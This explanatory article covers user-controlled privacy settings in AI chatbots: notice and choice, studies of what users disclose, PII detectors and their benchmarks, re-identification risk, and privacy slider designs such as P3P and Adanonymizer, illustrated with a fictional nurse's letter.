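# User-controlled privacy settings in AI chatbots and assistants, and the notice-and-choice principle

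## The notice-and-choice principle and what people tell chatbots

User-controlled privacy settings in AI chatbots let people decide how much personal information a chatbot, and the company that runs it, receives about them. A chatbot is a program, such as ChatGPT or Google Gemini, that answers written messages (prompts) using a large language model, a system trained on an enormous quantity of text to generate text of its own. The settings range from an account switch that keeps conversations out of future training to software that marks the personal details in a prompt before it leaves the user's computer. Almost all of them apply an older principle of privacy policy called notice and choice, under which an organisation may use personal information if it tells people what it does with that information and lets them decide. Personal information is anything that relates to an identifiable person,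 including a diagnosis or a political opinion as well as a name. An identifier is a narrower category, a detail that points to one person, such as an email address or an ID number.

### Origins of the principle

The principle grew out of unease about computer databases. In 1972 an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) began to study what automated record-keeping was doing to citizens. The result, a year later, was HEW's *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, in which the committee, by then under Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation, proposed a federal Code of Fair Information Practice. It had five principles:

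- No organisation may keep a personal data system in secret.
- People must have a way to learn what a record holds about them and how the organisation uses it.
- People must have a way to stop information they gave for one purpose from serving another without their consent.
- People must have a way to correct their records.
- Organisations must make sure that the data are reliable enough for their purpose, and must guard against misuse.

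Notice comes from the ban on secret record systems and the right to learn what a record holds, and choice comes from the rule about using information for new purposes. The committee saw nothing inherently unfair in trading some privacy for a benefit, but said that "both parties to the exchange should participate in setting the terms."

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's consumer protection agency, applied these ideas to the web. In *Fair Information Practice Principles*, part of its 1998 report to Congress on online privacy, it sorted a quarter-century of such codes under the headings of notice, choice, access, security and enforcement. It put notice first, reasoning that people cannot make a sensible choice about a practice, or complain about it, if they do not know it exists. Choice mainly concerned secondary uses of data, meaning uses beyond the transaction itself, such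 as adding a customer to a mailing list or selling the list. Companies could ask people to opt in, so that the use required their agreement, or let them opt out, so that it went ahead unless they objected. The Commission added that companies could also let consumers tailor what they reveal and for which uses. By 2000 it had concluded that legislation was needed to ensure fair practice online.

European law also holds that people should be informed and able to refuse, but it sets a stricter standard for consent. The EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" sign of a person's wishes, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes do not count, according to the passage reproduced in *GDPR Recital 32* on Deceptive Design, a website about manipulative interfaces.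 The FTC treated opt-outs as one form of choice, but in Europe a person who never touches an opt-out has not consented. The European Data Protection Board, which issues guidance on the GDPR, goes further in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020). It presumes that consent is not free when a company makes it a non-negotiable part of its terms, such as when a photo-editing app does not work unless users share their location for advertising. Even valid consent does not entitle a company to collect data that its stated purpose does not require.

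European companies do not always need consent to use personal data. Consent is one of six lawful grounds, and another is the company's "legitimate interest", which must be weighed against people's rights but does not require their agreement. AI companies often rely on it for training, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German news report, though whether the law allows this has been disputed. On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed a negotiating position on changes to the GDPR, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Their text would state explicitly that developers may use personal data to build and run AI on this ground. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the definition of personal data would stay the same. The proposal is not law, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position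 only in February 2027. If the proposal survives, Europeans' choice over training will depend little on consent.

Critics have long argued that notice and choice work badly on websites, because the notice is a long policy that few visitors read and the choice is often to accept everything or leave. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), reviewing the research in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, add that notices and choices are often poorly matched, so a visitor may read a notice and find no useful choice attached to it.

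### An empty box instead of a form

A company whose web form has fields for an email address and a date of birth can list both in its privacy policy beforehand. A chatbot has a single empty text box, and no one, including the provider, knows in advance what people will type into it.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, read 200 real ChatGPT conversations that people had shared through a browser extension, and found identifiers in 106 of them. The researchers drew only on conversations that a detection program had flagged, and favoured those with the most flags, so the figure doesn't show how common identifiers are. The conversations do show how people come to disclose personal details. One person, apparently a primary school teacher, asked for a lesson plan and mentioned the grade, school and district, which together might identify the teacher. Another pasted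 in code that needed fixing, which included two phone numbers unrelated to the bug. Users who wanted data analysis often pasted whole tables. In a conversation where ChatGPT played a therapist, the user supplied more detail with each round of advice, much as people do with each other.

Much of what people paste into chatbots is about someone else. One user who wanted advice on a complaint about their living conditions included their emails with the staff member handling it, which contained both people's names, email addresses and phone numbers. The staff member received no notice and had no choice, because even a well-written privacy policy addresses only the user.

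### The path of a prompt

While the tenant is still typing the complaint, the text is on the tenant's own device, and a change made there takes effect at every later stage of processing. The tenant can leave out the emails and describe the dispute in general terms. The tenant or a tool can also replace the staff member's name with a label such as [NAME1], or the building's name with "an apartment block".

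When a user presses send, the text goes to the provider's computers. Zhang and colleagues note that most popular chatbots run in the cloud because the models need a lot of computing power and the companies want to moderate content. Users can choose at this point whether to send the message to this provider at all, whether to log in, and whether to use a temporary chat mode if the service has one. A few run a model on their own machine, so they don't send the text to a provider. If the chatbot has plugins, it may pass part of the message to another company, and a user could approve or refuse that step too. People seem to understand this sharing poorly. Wang and colleagues asked 21 participants to book a hotel through ChatGPT, which used an Expedia extension, and through Gemini, which used Google's own hotel service, and then to draw where their data went. The drawings for ChatGPT were simpler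 and more alike, and participants trusted it more, even though it was the one that involved an outside company.

The provider then stores the conversation, and the obvious choices to offer users are deletion and time limits. But courts can subpoena chats without the user's permission, and the confidentiality that US law gives conversations with a clinician does not cover them (*Engagement-Optimized Care*, 2026). The provider's staff may also read conversations. A setting could control this, but people would first have to know that it happens. In *Hoovered up as a data point* (2025), Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues surveyed 211 chatbot users in the UK. While 91% thought it possible that staff read chats, only 40% had heard of it before. About a quarter had read their chatbot's privacy policy.

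The timing of a user's choice matters most at the next stage, training. A model can memorise pieces of the text it trains on and reproduce them later. Removing one conversation from a finished model would in practice mean training it again from scratch, so a user who opts out afterwards protects only future chats. The last stage is memory, where many assistants carry facts from one conversation into the next. A user could switch this off or edit the stored facts one by one. Providers offer settings for several of these stages, with defaults and side effects that differ between companies.

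### How much people disclose

Estimates of how much people tell chatbots depend heavily on whether researchers ask them or read their chats. When asked, people describe themselves as fairly careful. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises answers from 277 chatbot users, mostly European, who reported sharing little overall. They commonly reported sharing details about their jobs and education, but rarely login credentials, criminal records, religion or political views. In the British survey, 93% were not at all willing to share banking details, even where the task called for them, but only 21% ruled out sharing health and medical history.

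People seem less careful in chat logs. Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024), in *Trust No Bot*, sampled 5,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats that people agreed to share in return for free chatbot access. A commercial detection program found some identifier in more than 70% of the queries, including 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code. The 70% figure overstates how often people reveal personal information, because the program also counted organisations, characters in stories and bits of code that it mistook for web addresses. But the program also missed sensitive topics, such as drug use or sexual preferences, that appeared without an identifier in the usual sense in almost 15% of queries. Volunteers who share their logs for free access may not behave like other people, so neither the 70% nor the 15% figure transfers directly to ordinary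 users.

A reader can also learn more from a conversation than the user discloses. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, had a language model play 240 people with profiles from a US health survey, each talking to a chatbot about a difficult period. The simulated users were told to treat their personal details as private by default. A separate model then tried to guess 21 attributes from the conversation alone. It could recover 33–41% of each profile, and 239 of the 240 conversations revealed at least one sensitive fact about mental health. The simulated users are a limitation, although the overall volume of disclosure was comparable to that in real counselling transcripts.

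*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 300 US adults who use ChatGPT. Of these, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, which placed chats above emails and social media posts but below phone calls and text messages. Yet 47% had used ChatGPT for health or wellness advice, 35% for personal finances, 27% for mental health support and 13% for legal guidance. Respondents also tended to doubt that their conversations would stay private, averaging 40 on a scale where 50 is neutral and 100 is strong agreement.

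This may not be the disconnect between concern and behaviour that Tran and colleagues describe. People think of their medical history as sensitive but tell it to doctors because a doctor can't help without it. Zhang and colleagues' 2023 interviews with 19 chatbot users suggest that many make a similar trade-off, with a poorer understanding of what they are agreeing to. Eight accepted the risk to get the result they wanted. One, who had shared details of her work experience to get help with her résumé, said that without them ChatGPT "won't work". Five avoided some tasks altogether. A man who wanted financial advice couldn't bring himself to give his income or mention his children, got generic answers, and gave up.

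Fifteen of the 19 had also tried to get some of both by editing what they sent. One replaced the name of her college with that of another in the same university system. Two removed the personal details from emails, had ChatGPT revise the text, and put the details back by hand, a procedure that later tools automate as write-back. This editing takes effort, and convenience often determined what participants shared. One uploaded PDFs of original research data because the interface made it easy, while another pasted only parts of her résumé because selecting all of it was tedious.

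The participants also lacked information they needed to judge the exchange. Several thought ChatGPT looked up answers like a search engine, and others thought their messages were used only to rate its replies. Either belief makes it hard to see how a postcode in a prompt could appear in a stranger's answer. Most had not heard that they could opt out of training. One participant called the exchange "a fair game", a phrase Zhang and colleagues used in their title to dispute the idea.

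### Contextual integrity

The comparison with a doctor is close to the central idea of contextual integrity, a theory of privacy from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. On this view, a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of the setting it came from, so privacy is not the same as secrecy or control. To describe a flow, one has to specify the type of information, the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, and the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information passes, such as confidentiality or consent. Changing any of these can turn an acceptable flow into a violation. A patient who describes a symptom to a doctor and then types the same sentence into a chatbot has changed the recipient and lost the duty of confidentiality.

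Notice and choice leaves out the other people whose information a user shares. The tenant who pasted in the staff member's emails had agreed to the provider's terms, so on a notice-and-choice view nothing went wrong. Contextual integrity also covers the staff member, whose phone number went to a housing complainant for one purpose and ended up with a technology company. Two interviewees worried about passing on other people's information without asking, and one said it was "not my decision to make". Another saw no harm in uploading research data with other people's full names, but disliked the idea of anyone doing the same to her.

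Tran and colleagues tested the theory by asking each respondent to rate 30 short scenarios in which somebody obtained their ChatGPT conversations. The researchers randomly varied seven features of the scenarios, including the recipient, the purpose, the country, the kind of conversation and whether the user had agreed. Under the theory, ratings should differ between a hospital and an insurance company, and between research and advertising. Neither recipient nor purpose made a detectable difference. Only the terms of transmission did, namely consent, anonymisation and the removal of identifiers. Respondents may have regarded any sharing of their conversations as inappropriate, whoever received them. They may also have skimmed the scenarios because seven details changed at once.

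In the most reassuring version of the scenario, the user consented in advance and the data was anonymised, with identifiers removed. The estimated appropriateness rating was still only 41 out of 100, on the disapproving side of neutral. Not telling the user lowered the rating by about 4 points, and leaving identifiers in lowered it by 2. Ratings were practically the same whether users were asked for consent or only told, with a difference of 0.4 points that could easily be due to chance. In this experiment, then, notice had a small effect and choice added nothing measurable. But the experiment tested hypothetical sharing by a company after the fact, so it doesn't show how people judge a choice they make themselves, about their own words, before any data is sent.

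Designers of newer privacy tools have concentrated on that moment, moving both notice and choice from the policy document into the chat window. One kind of tool highlights the phone number in the tenant's draft and lets the user click to replace it with a label. Another shows a curve of the answer quality to expect depending on how much the user withholds, and the user drags along it to choose. This is a more literal version of the tailoring that the FTC had in mind in 1998. In the interviews, one woman was comfortable giving ChatGPT her name but lied about her weight, another shared her weight freely, and a third guarded her name. No single default would have suited them all, which is a good reason for such tailoring. The older objections to notice and choice remain even without the long document, and the staff member still has no say. But if the software finds the phone number, the user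 is at least deciding about something they can see.

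## Finding the personal information in a message

A tool can only help people hide details that it has found. Software that swaps names for labels, a slider that sets how much to withhold and a curve that predicts the cost to the answer all start from a list of the personal details in the prompt. Drawing up that list is the job of a program called a detector. The people and the hospital in this example are fictional:

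> I'm Laura Benton, I'm 34 and I work as a nurse at Mesquite Ridge Hospital in Tucson. Please write a letter to my manager, Carol Reyes, asking to be taken off night shifts because of my epilepsy.

The message has seven personal details, and the letter depends on them to very different degrees.

| Detail | Kind | What the letter needs |
|---|---|---|
| Laura Benton | Name | A signature, so a label will do until write-back |
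| 34 | Age | Nothing |
| Nurse | Occupation | Some idea of the job |
| Mesquite Ridge Hospital | Employer | A label, or "the hospital" |
| Tucson | Place | Nothing |
| Carol Reyes | Another person's name | A greeting, so a label will do until write-back |
| Epilepsy | Health | A reason, though perhaps not the diagnosis |

Whether to mention epilepsy is a hard choice because it is both the most sensitive detail and the most useful one. Lack of sleep can trigger seizures, so a chatbot that knows the diagnosis can explain in the letter why night work is a problem. If Benton writes "a medical condition" instead, she will probably get a vaguer letter. A detector can flag the word, but it can't determine whether a better letter is worth disclosing her diagnosis.

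### From categories to numbered labels

*Rescriber* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a browser extension that checks a ChatGPT prompt for personal information when the user stops typing, so the user can edit the flagged details before sending. Its detector is an ordinary language model with written instructions, which makes the steps easy to follow.

The instructions first list 13 categories. Some cover identifiers, such as names, email addresses and ID numbers. Others cover details that identify someone only in combination, such as places and ages, or that are sensitive in themselves, such as health and finances. The model must pick out every detail that fits a category, in the smallest unit it can, and return it with the category's name in a fixed format that the extension can read. It should ignore public information, such as a mention of Taylor Swift, but treat a line about Sam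 Altman emailing a colleague as private.

A perfect run on Benton's message would return both names, the hospital as an affiliation, Tucson as a location, 34 as a demographic attribute and epilepsy as health information. It would leave out "nurse" because none of the 13 categories covers occupations.

The extension then gives each detail a label made of its category and a number, so that Benton becomes [NAME1] and Reyes [NAME2]. Without the numbers, the chatbot could not tell who is writing to whom. If Benton chooses replacement, the extension swaps every occurrence of a detail for its label. It starts with the longest details, since otherwise replacing an age of 15 would also change part of the year 2015. It keeps the table of labels and originals on her computer and uses it to put the originals back into the chatbot's answer.

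People also refer to the same person in several ways. In a pilot test, the extension replaced a person's first and last name but missed the same name with a comma in the middle. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a step that groups the variants of a name under one label. They added it only to the version that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, because it was too slow on the smaller model that could run on a laptop.

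### Running it on the user's device

If the detector runs on a company's server, the user has to send the unedited message there to learn what to remove from it. The GPT-4o version of Rescriber has this flaw, since it sends the draft to OpenAI to hide parts of it from OpenAI's chatbot. Zhou and colleagues built this version mainly to show what a large model could achieve. Their other version uses Meta's Llama3-8B, which runs on a recent Apple computer with at least 16 GB of memory. One interviewee assumed that the extension worked locally and stored nothing.

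Uzor, Al-Qudah and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding Your Conversations*, call a small local model of this kind a gatekeeper. They point out that opting out of training gives limited protection if the provider secures its data badly or operates under weak privacy laws or intrusive state surveillance. The provider still has the text after a user opts out, whereas a local filter removes personal information before the message is sent.

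Consumer products have begun to work this way. In September 2026 the AI search company Perplexity introduced a feature that checks files and messages on the user's Mac before anything goes to the cloud, according to Engadget's *Perplexity's Hybrid Compute splits sensitive tasks between cloud and local AI*. The feature suggests what to keep on the computer, and the user can review the suggestions. The company recommends at least 32 GB of memory, more than many ordinary laptops have.

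### How much detectors find

Recall is the share of the personal details in a text that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its findings that are correct. Zhou and colleagues measured both on 240 samples from Ai4Privacy, a public dataset of synthetic text, after two of them had hand-checked the labels for personal details. They also tested Presidio, a widely used open-source tool that combines fixed patterns, such as the format of a phone number, with older language software. They measured the delays for the two local tools on an Apple M2 computer with 24 GB of memory.

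| Detector | Precision | Recall | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, in the cloud | 0.94 | 0.88 | 1.4 seconds |
| Llama3-8B, local | 0.94 | 0.63 | 2.0 seconds to the first detail, 3.4 to the last |
| Presidio, local | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.7 seconds |

GPT-4o and Llama3-8B were equally likely to be right when they flagged something, but Llama3-8B, which runs locally, missed more than a third of the details. This matters more as the message gets longer. If a detector missed each detail independently, GPT-4o would find all seven of Benton's details about 41% of the time and Llama3-8B about 4%. Real misses are not independent, so these figures are rough.

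Those results are for 2024 models, and detectors have since become smaller and faster. In April, OpenAI (2026) released Privacy Filter, a free download that can run in a web browser or on a laptop, according to *OpenAI Privacy Filter for detecting and masking PII in text*, a notice on the company's forum. Privacy Filter labels every piece of the text in a single pass, whereas Rescriber's model writes out a list. OpenAI reported 94% precision and 98% recall on a large synthetic benchmark.

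The filter did less well in an outside test. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran it on 32 benchmarks in 14 languages and measured its F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. The filter scored 0.86 on Ai4Privacy text but only 0.46 on medical text and 0.45 on legal text. It was better at finding email addresses (0.78 on average), which look alike everywhere, than people's names (0.40). It scored below 0.05 on names in Persian and Ukrainian text. Presidio scored lower than the filter on all the English benchmarks of personal information, and GPT-4o scored higher on the medical text (0.70).

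The benchmark may partly explain the poor medical score. The filter found 82% of the details there, but only a third of its findings counted as correct. Hsu and Berlin (2026) note in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* that this benchmark counts identifiers only when they belong to the author of the text. Under this rule, flagging Carol Reyes in Benton's message would count as an error, although a user might well want that name hidden. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026), a detector with 42 types of detail, scored highest of five systems on the same benchmark.

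Hsu and Berlin, who work at Cisco, show that a detector's score depends heavily on how a benchmark labels personal information. One benchmark labels the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, though the sentence doesn't mention a passport. Hsu and Berlin had a language model relabel two benchmarks under stricter written definitions, then scored the same detector output against both sets of labels. Their own detector found 92% of social security numbers by the new labels and 24% by the old ones. The new labels follow their own definitions and so naturally favour their detector, but it also had the highest recall in nine of 14 comparisons under the original labels. It takes about 20 milliseconds per message on a professional graphics processor, compared with 174 for Privacy Filter.

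A detector's scores also don't measure how well it finds details outside its categories. Hsu and Berlin's detector covers 12 kinds of structured identifier, such as card and passport numbers. Benton's message contains none of them, so the detector could work perfectly and flag nothing. Privacy Filter has eight categories and should find the two names, and perhaps Tucson as part of an address, but it has no category for age, occupation, employer or illness. Perplexity's *pplx-pii-masking* adds a ninth category for other personal information and a separate score for how sensitive the whole conversation is. For this message, Rescriber's broader list of categories from 2024 could be more useful than a newer detector with better scores.

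### Missed details and false alarms

*ASIRF* (2026), a proposal for redacting company documents, puts recall first on the grounds that a missed value is a serious failure, while a false alarm only removes a little too much. This argument is stronger when users review the results themselves. Benton can ignore a word that Rescriber wrongly highlights, but she may not notice if it misses "epilepsy", and she can't take the message back once she has sent it. She may be worse off than with no tool, because a few correct highlights could lead her to assume that the rest of the text is safe.

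Users also lost trust in the tool when it missed personal information. One of Zhou and colleagues' 12 participants said of a version that overlooked a sensitive detail, "It loses all of its reputability with me right away." The same person became sceptical when GPT-4o flagged something on a second run that it had not flagged on the first.

But false alarms cause problems too. If a detector mistakes "night shifts" for a description of time and software replaces it automatically, the chatbot would have to write a letter asking to be taken off [TIME1]. Frequent false alarms may also lead people to dismiss the highlights, including the correct ones. In their main comparison, Hsu and Berlin set each detector to raise a false alarm in at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations for any one category. Developers can also adjust the balance between false alarms and missed details in Privacy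 Filter. More false alarms are acceptable in a tool that asks the user about each detail than in one that edits automatically.

### What the remaining text reveals

Even a detector with perfect recall can leave a person identifiable. If Benton replaces both names and the hospital, the provider still receives a message from a 34-year-old nurse in Tucson who has epilepsy and works nights. Few people fit that description, and any of her colleagues would recognise her. *Reversibility-Verified De-identification for Cloud-Local LLM Inference* (2026) gives a similar case, in which a 67-year-old asks for exercise advice and mentions a named hospital, a recent heart procedure and a daily medicine. Details that identify someone only in combination are called indirect identifiers. Research from 2000 found that the combination of postcode, date of birth and gender was unique for 87% of Americans.

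A language model can also work out details that the user left out, so deleting a detail doesn't necessarily hide it. If Benton deleted "Tucson" but mentioned the desert and a two-hour drive to Phoenix, a model could make a good guess at the city.

Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RAT-Bench*, measured how often a person can still be identified from anonymised text. They built 100 fictional people from US census records and had a model write texts that mentioned five indirect identifiers for each person, such as occupation and marital status, and one direct identifier, such as a phone number. Some texts gave these details in standard form, some used slang or odd formats, and others only implied them. The researchers ran 12 anonymisation tools on the texts and asked GPT-4.1 to guess the details from what was left. A person counted as re-identified if GPT-4.1 recovered a direct identifier,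 or if fewer than five people in the United States were likely to share the details it guessed.

| Tool | Standard form | Unusual form | Only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Azure (Microsoft's commercial detector) | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 with a prompt from Anthropic | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1-8B with Rescriber's prompt | 36% | 63% | 25% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
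| GPT-4.1 with Rescriber's prompt | 45% | 76% | 30% |

The percentages are the share of people the model could still re-identify. Azure did best partly because it also deleted a good deal of harmless text. When details appeared in standard form, the tools usually removed the direct identifiers, and most of the remaining risk came from the indirect ones. The tools hardly helped when details were only implied.

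With Rescriber's prompt, the small Llama model protected people better than GPT-4.1 did. Zhou and colleagues had noticed that the small model often flagged details outside the prompt's list, such as weight and height, possibly because it follows instructions less well. The list leaves out occupation and marital status, so flagging unlisted details may have helped here.

The test is harsher than everyday use because Krčo and colleagues chose people whose details made them easy to single out, and the texts had at least 750 words, far more than Benton's message. However, they used GPT-4.1 for the guessing, and current models are much stronger.

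They also tried a more thorough method, in which one model tries to guess the person's attributes and another rewords the text to defeat the guess. Given the exact list of attributes to protect, this method cut re-identification to 2% for details in standard form. The rate was 44% when the list included only five of the 15 attributes, and 56% with Presidio's general-purpose list. A user who writes freely is closer to the cases with incomplete lists, because no one can list in advance which details will identify that person.

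Researchers have also re-identified real people. *AgentDoxx* (2026) describes earlier work that identified nine of 33 scientists from anonymised interviews. *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026) adds that AI agents have linked pseudonymous online accounts to their owners at scale, and concludes that anonymisers should be judged by how many people remain identifiable as well as by how many details they remove. A scientist's interview contains much more information than one request for a letter, but a chatbot user may send hundreds of messages. *Early Detection of Re-Identification Risk in Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2026) warns that harmless fragments from several messages can together identify someone, while existing detectors check each message separately. If Benton is logged in, the provider can connect the message to her account whatever it contains, so removing details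 protects her mainly against others who see the text later, such as hackers or someone to whom a future model repeats it.

### What sanitising costs the answer

Removing more personal information eventually makes the answers worse. Zhou and colleagues measured the loss by giving ChatGPT's model both the original prompt and the version a participant had edited with Rescriber. They generated ten answers to each and had GPT-4o compare the two sets on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant equal quality and lower scores favoured the original prompt. Answers about an email and a thank-you letter to a therapist averaged 2.8 to 2.9 for content, a barely noticeable loss. Answers about a data table averaged 2.4, because the model had trouble making sense of a table full of labels. The model also sometimes added its own labels, such as [Your Full Name].

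These figures cover only the 84% of attempts that satisfied the participant, so they leave out the cases where sanitising did the most damage. Uzor and colleagues also found no loss of quality and little delay in their experiments with people.

A letter is an easy case because the names in it hardly affect the wording, and write-back restores them at the end. Advice is harder, because without the age, the operation and the medicine, a chatbot can say little of use to the 67-year-old about exercise. For such requests the software has to judge which details the task needs as well as find them. *PII-Bench* (Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested the two skills separately, using prompts that pair a description of one or more people with a question. Models were adequate at finding personal details but much weaker at deciding which ones the question required, especially when the description involved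 several people. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) describes an anonymiser designed to make that judgement and hide only what the user's purpose does not need.

Even a perfect judgement of this kind would leave Benton's diagnosis in the message, because the letter needs a reason. She could instead have a model on her own computer write the letter, so that nothing leaves the computer. Jon Staff, who oversees Perplexity's Mac products, told Engadget that work done entirely by the strongest cloud models is almost always better, and that users should be able to choose their place on a "sliding scale" for each kind of work.

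## Sliders, trade-off curves and noise settings

Web browsers offered a sliding scale for privacy two decades before chatbots did. Microsoft (2001) announced in March of that year that its next browser, Internet Explorer 6, would let people choose a level of protection against cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer and often use to record what the visitor does. Rick Belluzzo, the company's president, said the feature would give people "critical notice and consent information". Such a slider replaces dozens of decisions with one. It works only if at each position the software does roughly what the user would have chosen case by case, and if the user has some idea what that is.

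### Privacy settings in early browsers

Internet Explorer 6 relied on the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a World Wide Web Consortium standard that lets websites write their privacy policies in a form software can read. The browser compared a condensed policy about cookies with the user's privacy level. At the default medium level, it rejected cookies from third parties (companies other than the site a person is visiting, such as advertisers) that had no such policy or that put identifiable information to secondary uses without offering people a choice. At the next level up, an opt-out was no longer enough, and third parties had to ask people to opt in. The finished browser had six positions, from blocking all cookies to allowing all.

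The default affected people who never opened the settings. Soon after the browser's release in August 2001, eWeek's *IE* (2001) reported complaints from web companies whose cookies the browser was blocking. *User Interfaces for Privacy Agents* (Cranor, Guduru and Arjula, 2005) points out that the blocking also gave websites a reason to write P3P policies.

Choosing another position deliberately was harder. Cranor, Guduru and Arjula asked 12 AT&T employees, all with college degrees, to describe the browser's low setting in their own words, and most could not. They didn't know the terms "third-party cookie" and "compact policy". They also had trouble with "implicit consent", the browser's phrase for an opt-out, although all 12 could explain "opt-out".

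All 12 people could explain the low setting in Privacy Bird, a browser add-on that the same researchers had built at AT&T. It showed a bird in the corner of the window that was green at sites whose P3P policy matched the user's preferences, red where the two conflicted and yellow where the site had no P3P policy. Users could pick a high, medium or low setting, which ticked the relevant boxes in a list of 12 specific warnings on the same screen. A person who chose "low" could see that it turned on three warnings, two of them about medical data, and could add a fourth. The settings also produced clearly different results. Across 588 sites with P3P policies, the bird turned red at 25% on low, 50% on medium and 82% on high.

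The 12 testers then answered four questions about a website's practices, such as whether it might share their email address. They did this once with Privacy Bird, once with Internet Explorer's own policy summary and once by reading the written policy. With Privacy Bird they got 3.33 answers right on average and took 259 seconds. With the written policy they got 3.08 right in 285 seconds, and with Internet Explorer 2.58 in 408 seconds. Yet they rated Internet Explorer's summary easier than the written policy, at 2.83 against 2.08 out of 5. Many of the errors arose because the summary did not distinguish practices that applied to everyone from those that applied only to people who had agreed to them. The sample is tiny, and the testers knew that their employer had made Privacy Bird.

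Both tools needed websites to publish descriptions of their privacy practices, and most did not. Privacy Bird's users saw a yellow bird at most sites. In a survey, 309 of them rated the tool's usefulness at 2.9 out of 5, and expected it to be 4.0 if most sites adopted P3P. The descriptions that did exist were unreliable. In 2007 Cranor, Egelman and colleagues found that most P3P policies disagreed with the same site's written policy, and some meant something completely different. Microsoft eventually dropped the standard, and its *XML Elements for Custom Privacy Import Files* marks the custom privacy settings as obsolete. A chatbot tool that edits the prompt before sending it does not need these descriptions.

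### The trade-off curve in Adanonymizer

Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Adanonymizer*, built a chatbot plug-in that hides personal details before a prompt is sent and predicts how much hiding them will worsen the answer. They based the prediction on a survey that recruited 221 people and yielded 212 valid responses. Respondents rated 74 types of information for the risk of disclosing them and for their importance to the chatbot's answer. They often disclosed information they considered risky.

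Zhang and colleagues also report that risk and importance were not correlated. The design depends on this, because if the two are unrelated, some details are risky but hardly useful, and hiding them barely reduces quality. If the riskiest details were always the ones a chatbot needs most, every gain in privacy would reduce quality.

The team considered three designs. The first had separate sliders for privacy and answer quality. This let a user ask for full protection and a perfect answer at once, which may be impossible, so moving one slider would have to move the other. The second had a single slider, which avoids this problem but doesn't show how much privacy or quality the user loses with each step. The team chose the third, a two-dimensional panel with privacy on one axis and expected quality on the other. The user drags a point inside a blue region, and the edited prompt beside the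 panel changes as the point moves. A click shows the category of each hidden detail.

The edge of the possible combinations is the trade-off curve. For each detail *i* in the message, Adanonymizer has two numbers based on the survey. *P*<sub>i</sub> is the risk rating for that type of information. *M*<sub>i</sub> is high when a chatbot relies little on that type and low when it relies on it heavily, so it stands for the quality that survives if the detail goes. The tool normalises both sets of ratings to make them comparable. If the user sets a privacy threshold *p*, the tool hides every detail whose risk is above *p*, and it predicts quality from the hidden detail that the answer would miss most:

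expected quality at *p* = the smallest *M*<sub>i</sub> among details with *P*<sub>i</sub> > *p*

The curve joins the points (*p*, expected quality at *p*). Lowering the threshold hides more details, so the predicted quality stays the same or falls. After the user chooses a point, a language model on the user's computer replaces the hidden details, and only the edited prompt goes to the chatbot.

### One threshold for Benton's letter

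Benton's request for a letter about her night shifts contains seven personal details. The table gives the survey's average rating for each of their five categories, assuming that her manager's name counts as a contact and that her own name and age count as basic details. The last three columns show what would happen to each detail at three thresholds.

| Category | Benton's details | Risk | Influence on the answer | Threshold 5.0 | Threshold 4.5 | Threshold 4.2 |
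|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts | Carol Reyes | 5.11 | 4.29 | Hide | Hide | Hide |
| Work | Nurse, Mesquite Ridge Hospital | 5.07 | 4.91 | Hide | Hide | Hide |
| Health | Epilepsy | 4.77 | 4.61 | Send | Hide | Hide |
| Location | Tucson | 4.40 | 4.25 | Send | Send | Hide |
| Basic details | Laura Benton, 34 | 4.24 | 4.36 | Send | Send | Hide |

A threshold of 5.0 hides Benton's manager, job and hospital, but the provider still learns that Laura Benton, aged 34, of Tucson, has epilepsy. At 4.5 the diagnosis is also hidden, so the letter no longer gives its reason, but her name remains. At 4.2 everything is hidden. The best version for her would hide her name, age and city and keep the diagnosis, but no threshold produces it because the survey's respondents rated health information as riskier than any of those three details.

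The predicted quality is no better a guide. The ratings measure influence, so they have to be reversed to estimate surviving quality. One simple method is to subtract each from 8, which flips a seven-point scale. Work then gets the lowest score of the five, 3.09, against 3.39 for health. The formula uses only the lowest score among the hidden details, and work is hidden at all three thresholds, so the prediction is 3.09 each time. Benton's curve would be flat from 5.0 downwards, which suggests that once she has hidden the hospital, she can hide the diagnosis without further loss of quality. The opposite is true for this letter, because a label can replace the hospital but not the diagnosis.

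The real system uses the survey's finer types of information instead of these five averages, so it would treat a full name and an age separately and might well hide the name before the diagnosis. The finer ratings are still averages over many people and many kinds of request, and respondents did not rate health information with a letter about night shifts in mind. The influence ratings in the table span only 4.25 to 4.91, so they barely distinguish the categories. The lowest-score rule also ignores how small losses add up.

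It is also unclear whether risk and importance are unrelated, as Zhang and colleagues claim, because they give no statistic. The two correlate at about 0.5 across the five categories in the table, so riskier categories tended to be more important, but five points are far too few to settle the question. Some of the average risk ratings also differ between the paper's table and its text, so gaps as small as the one between contacts and work mean little.

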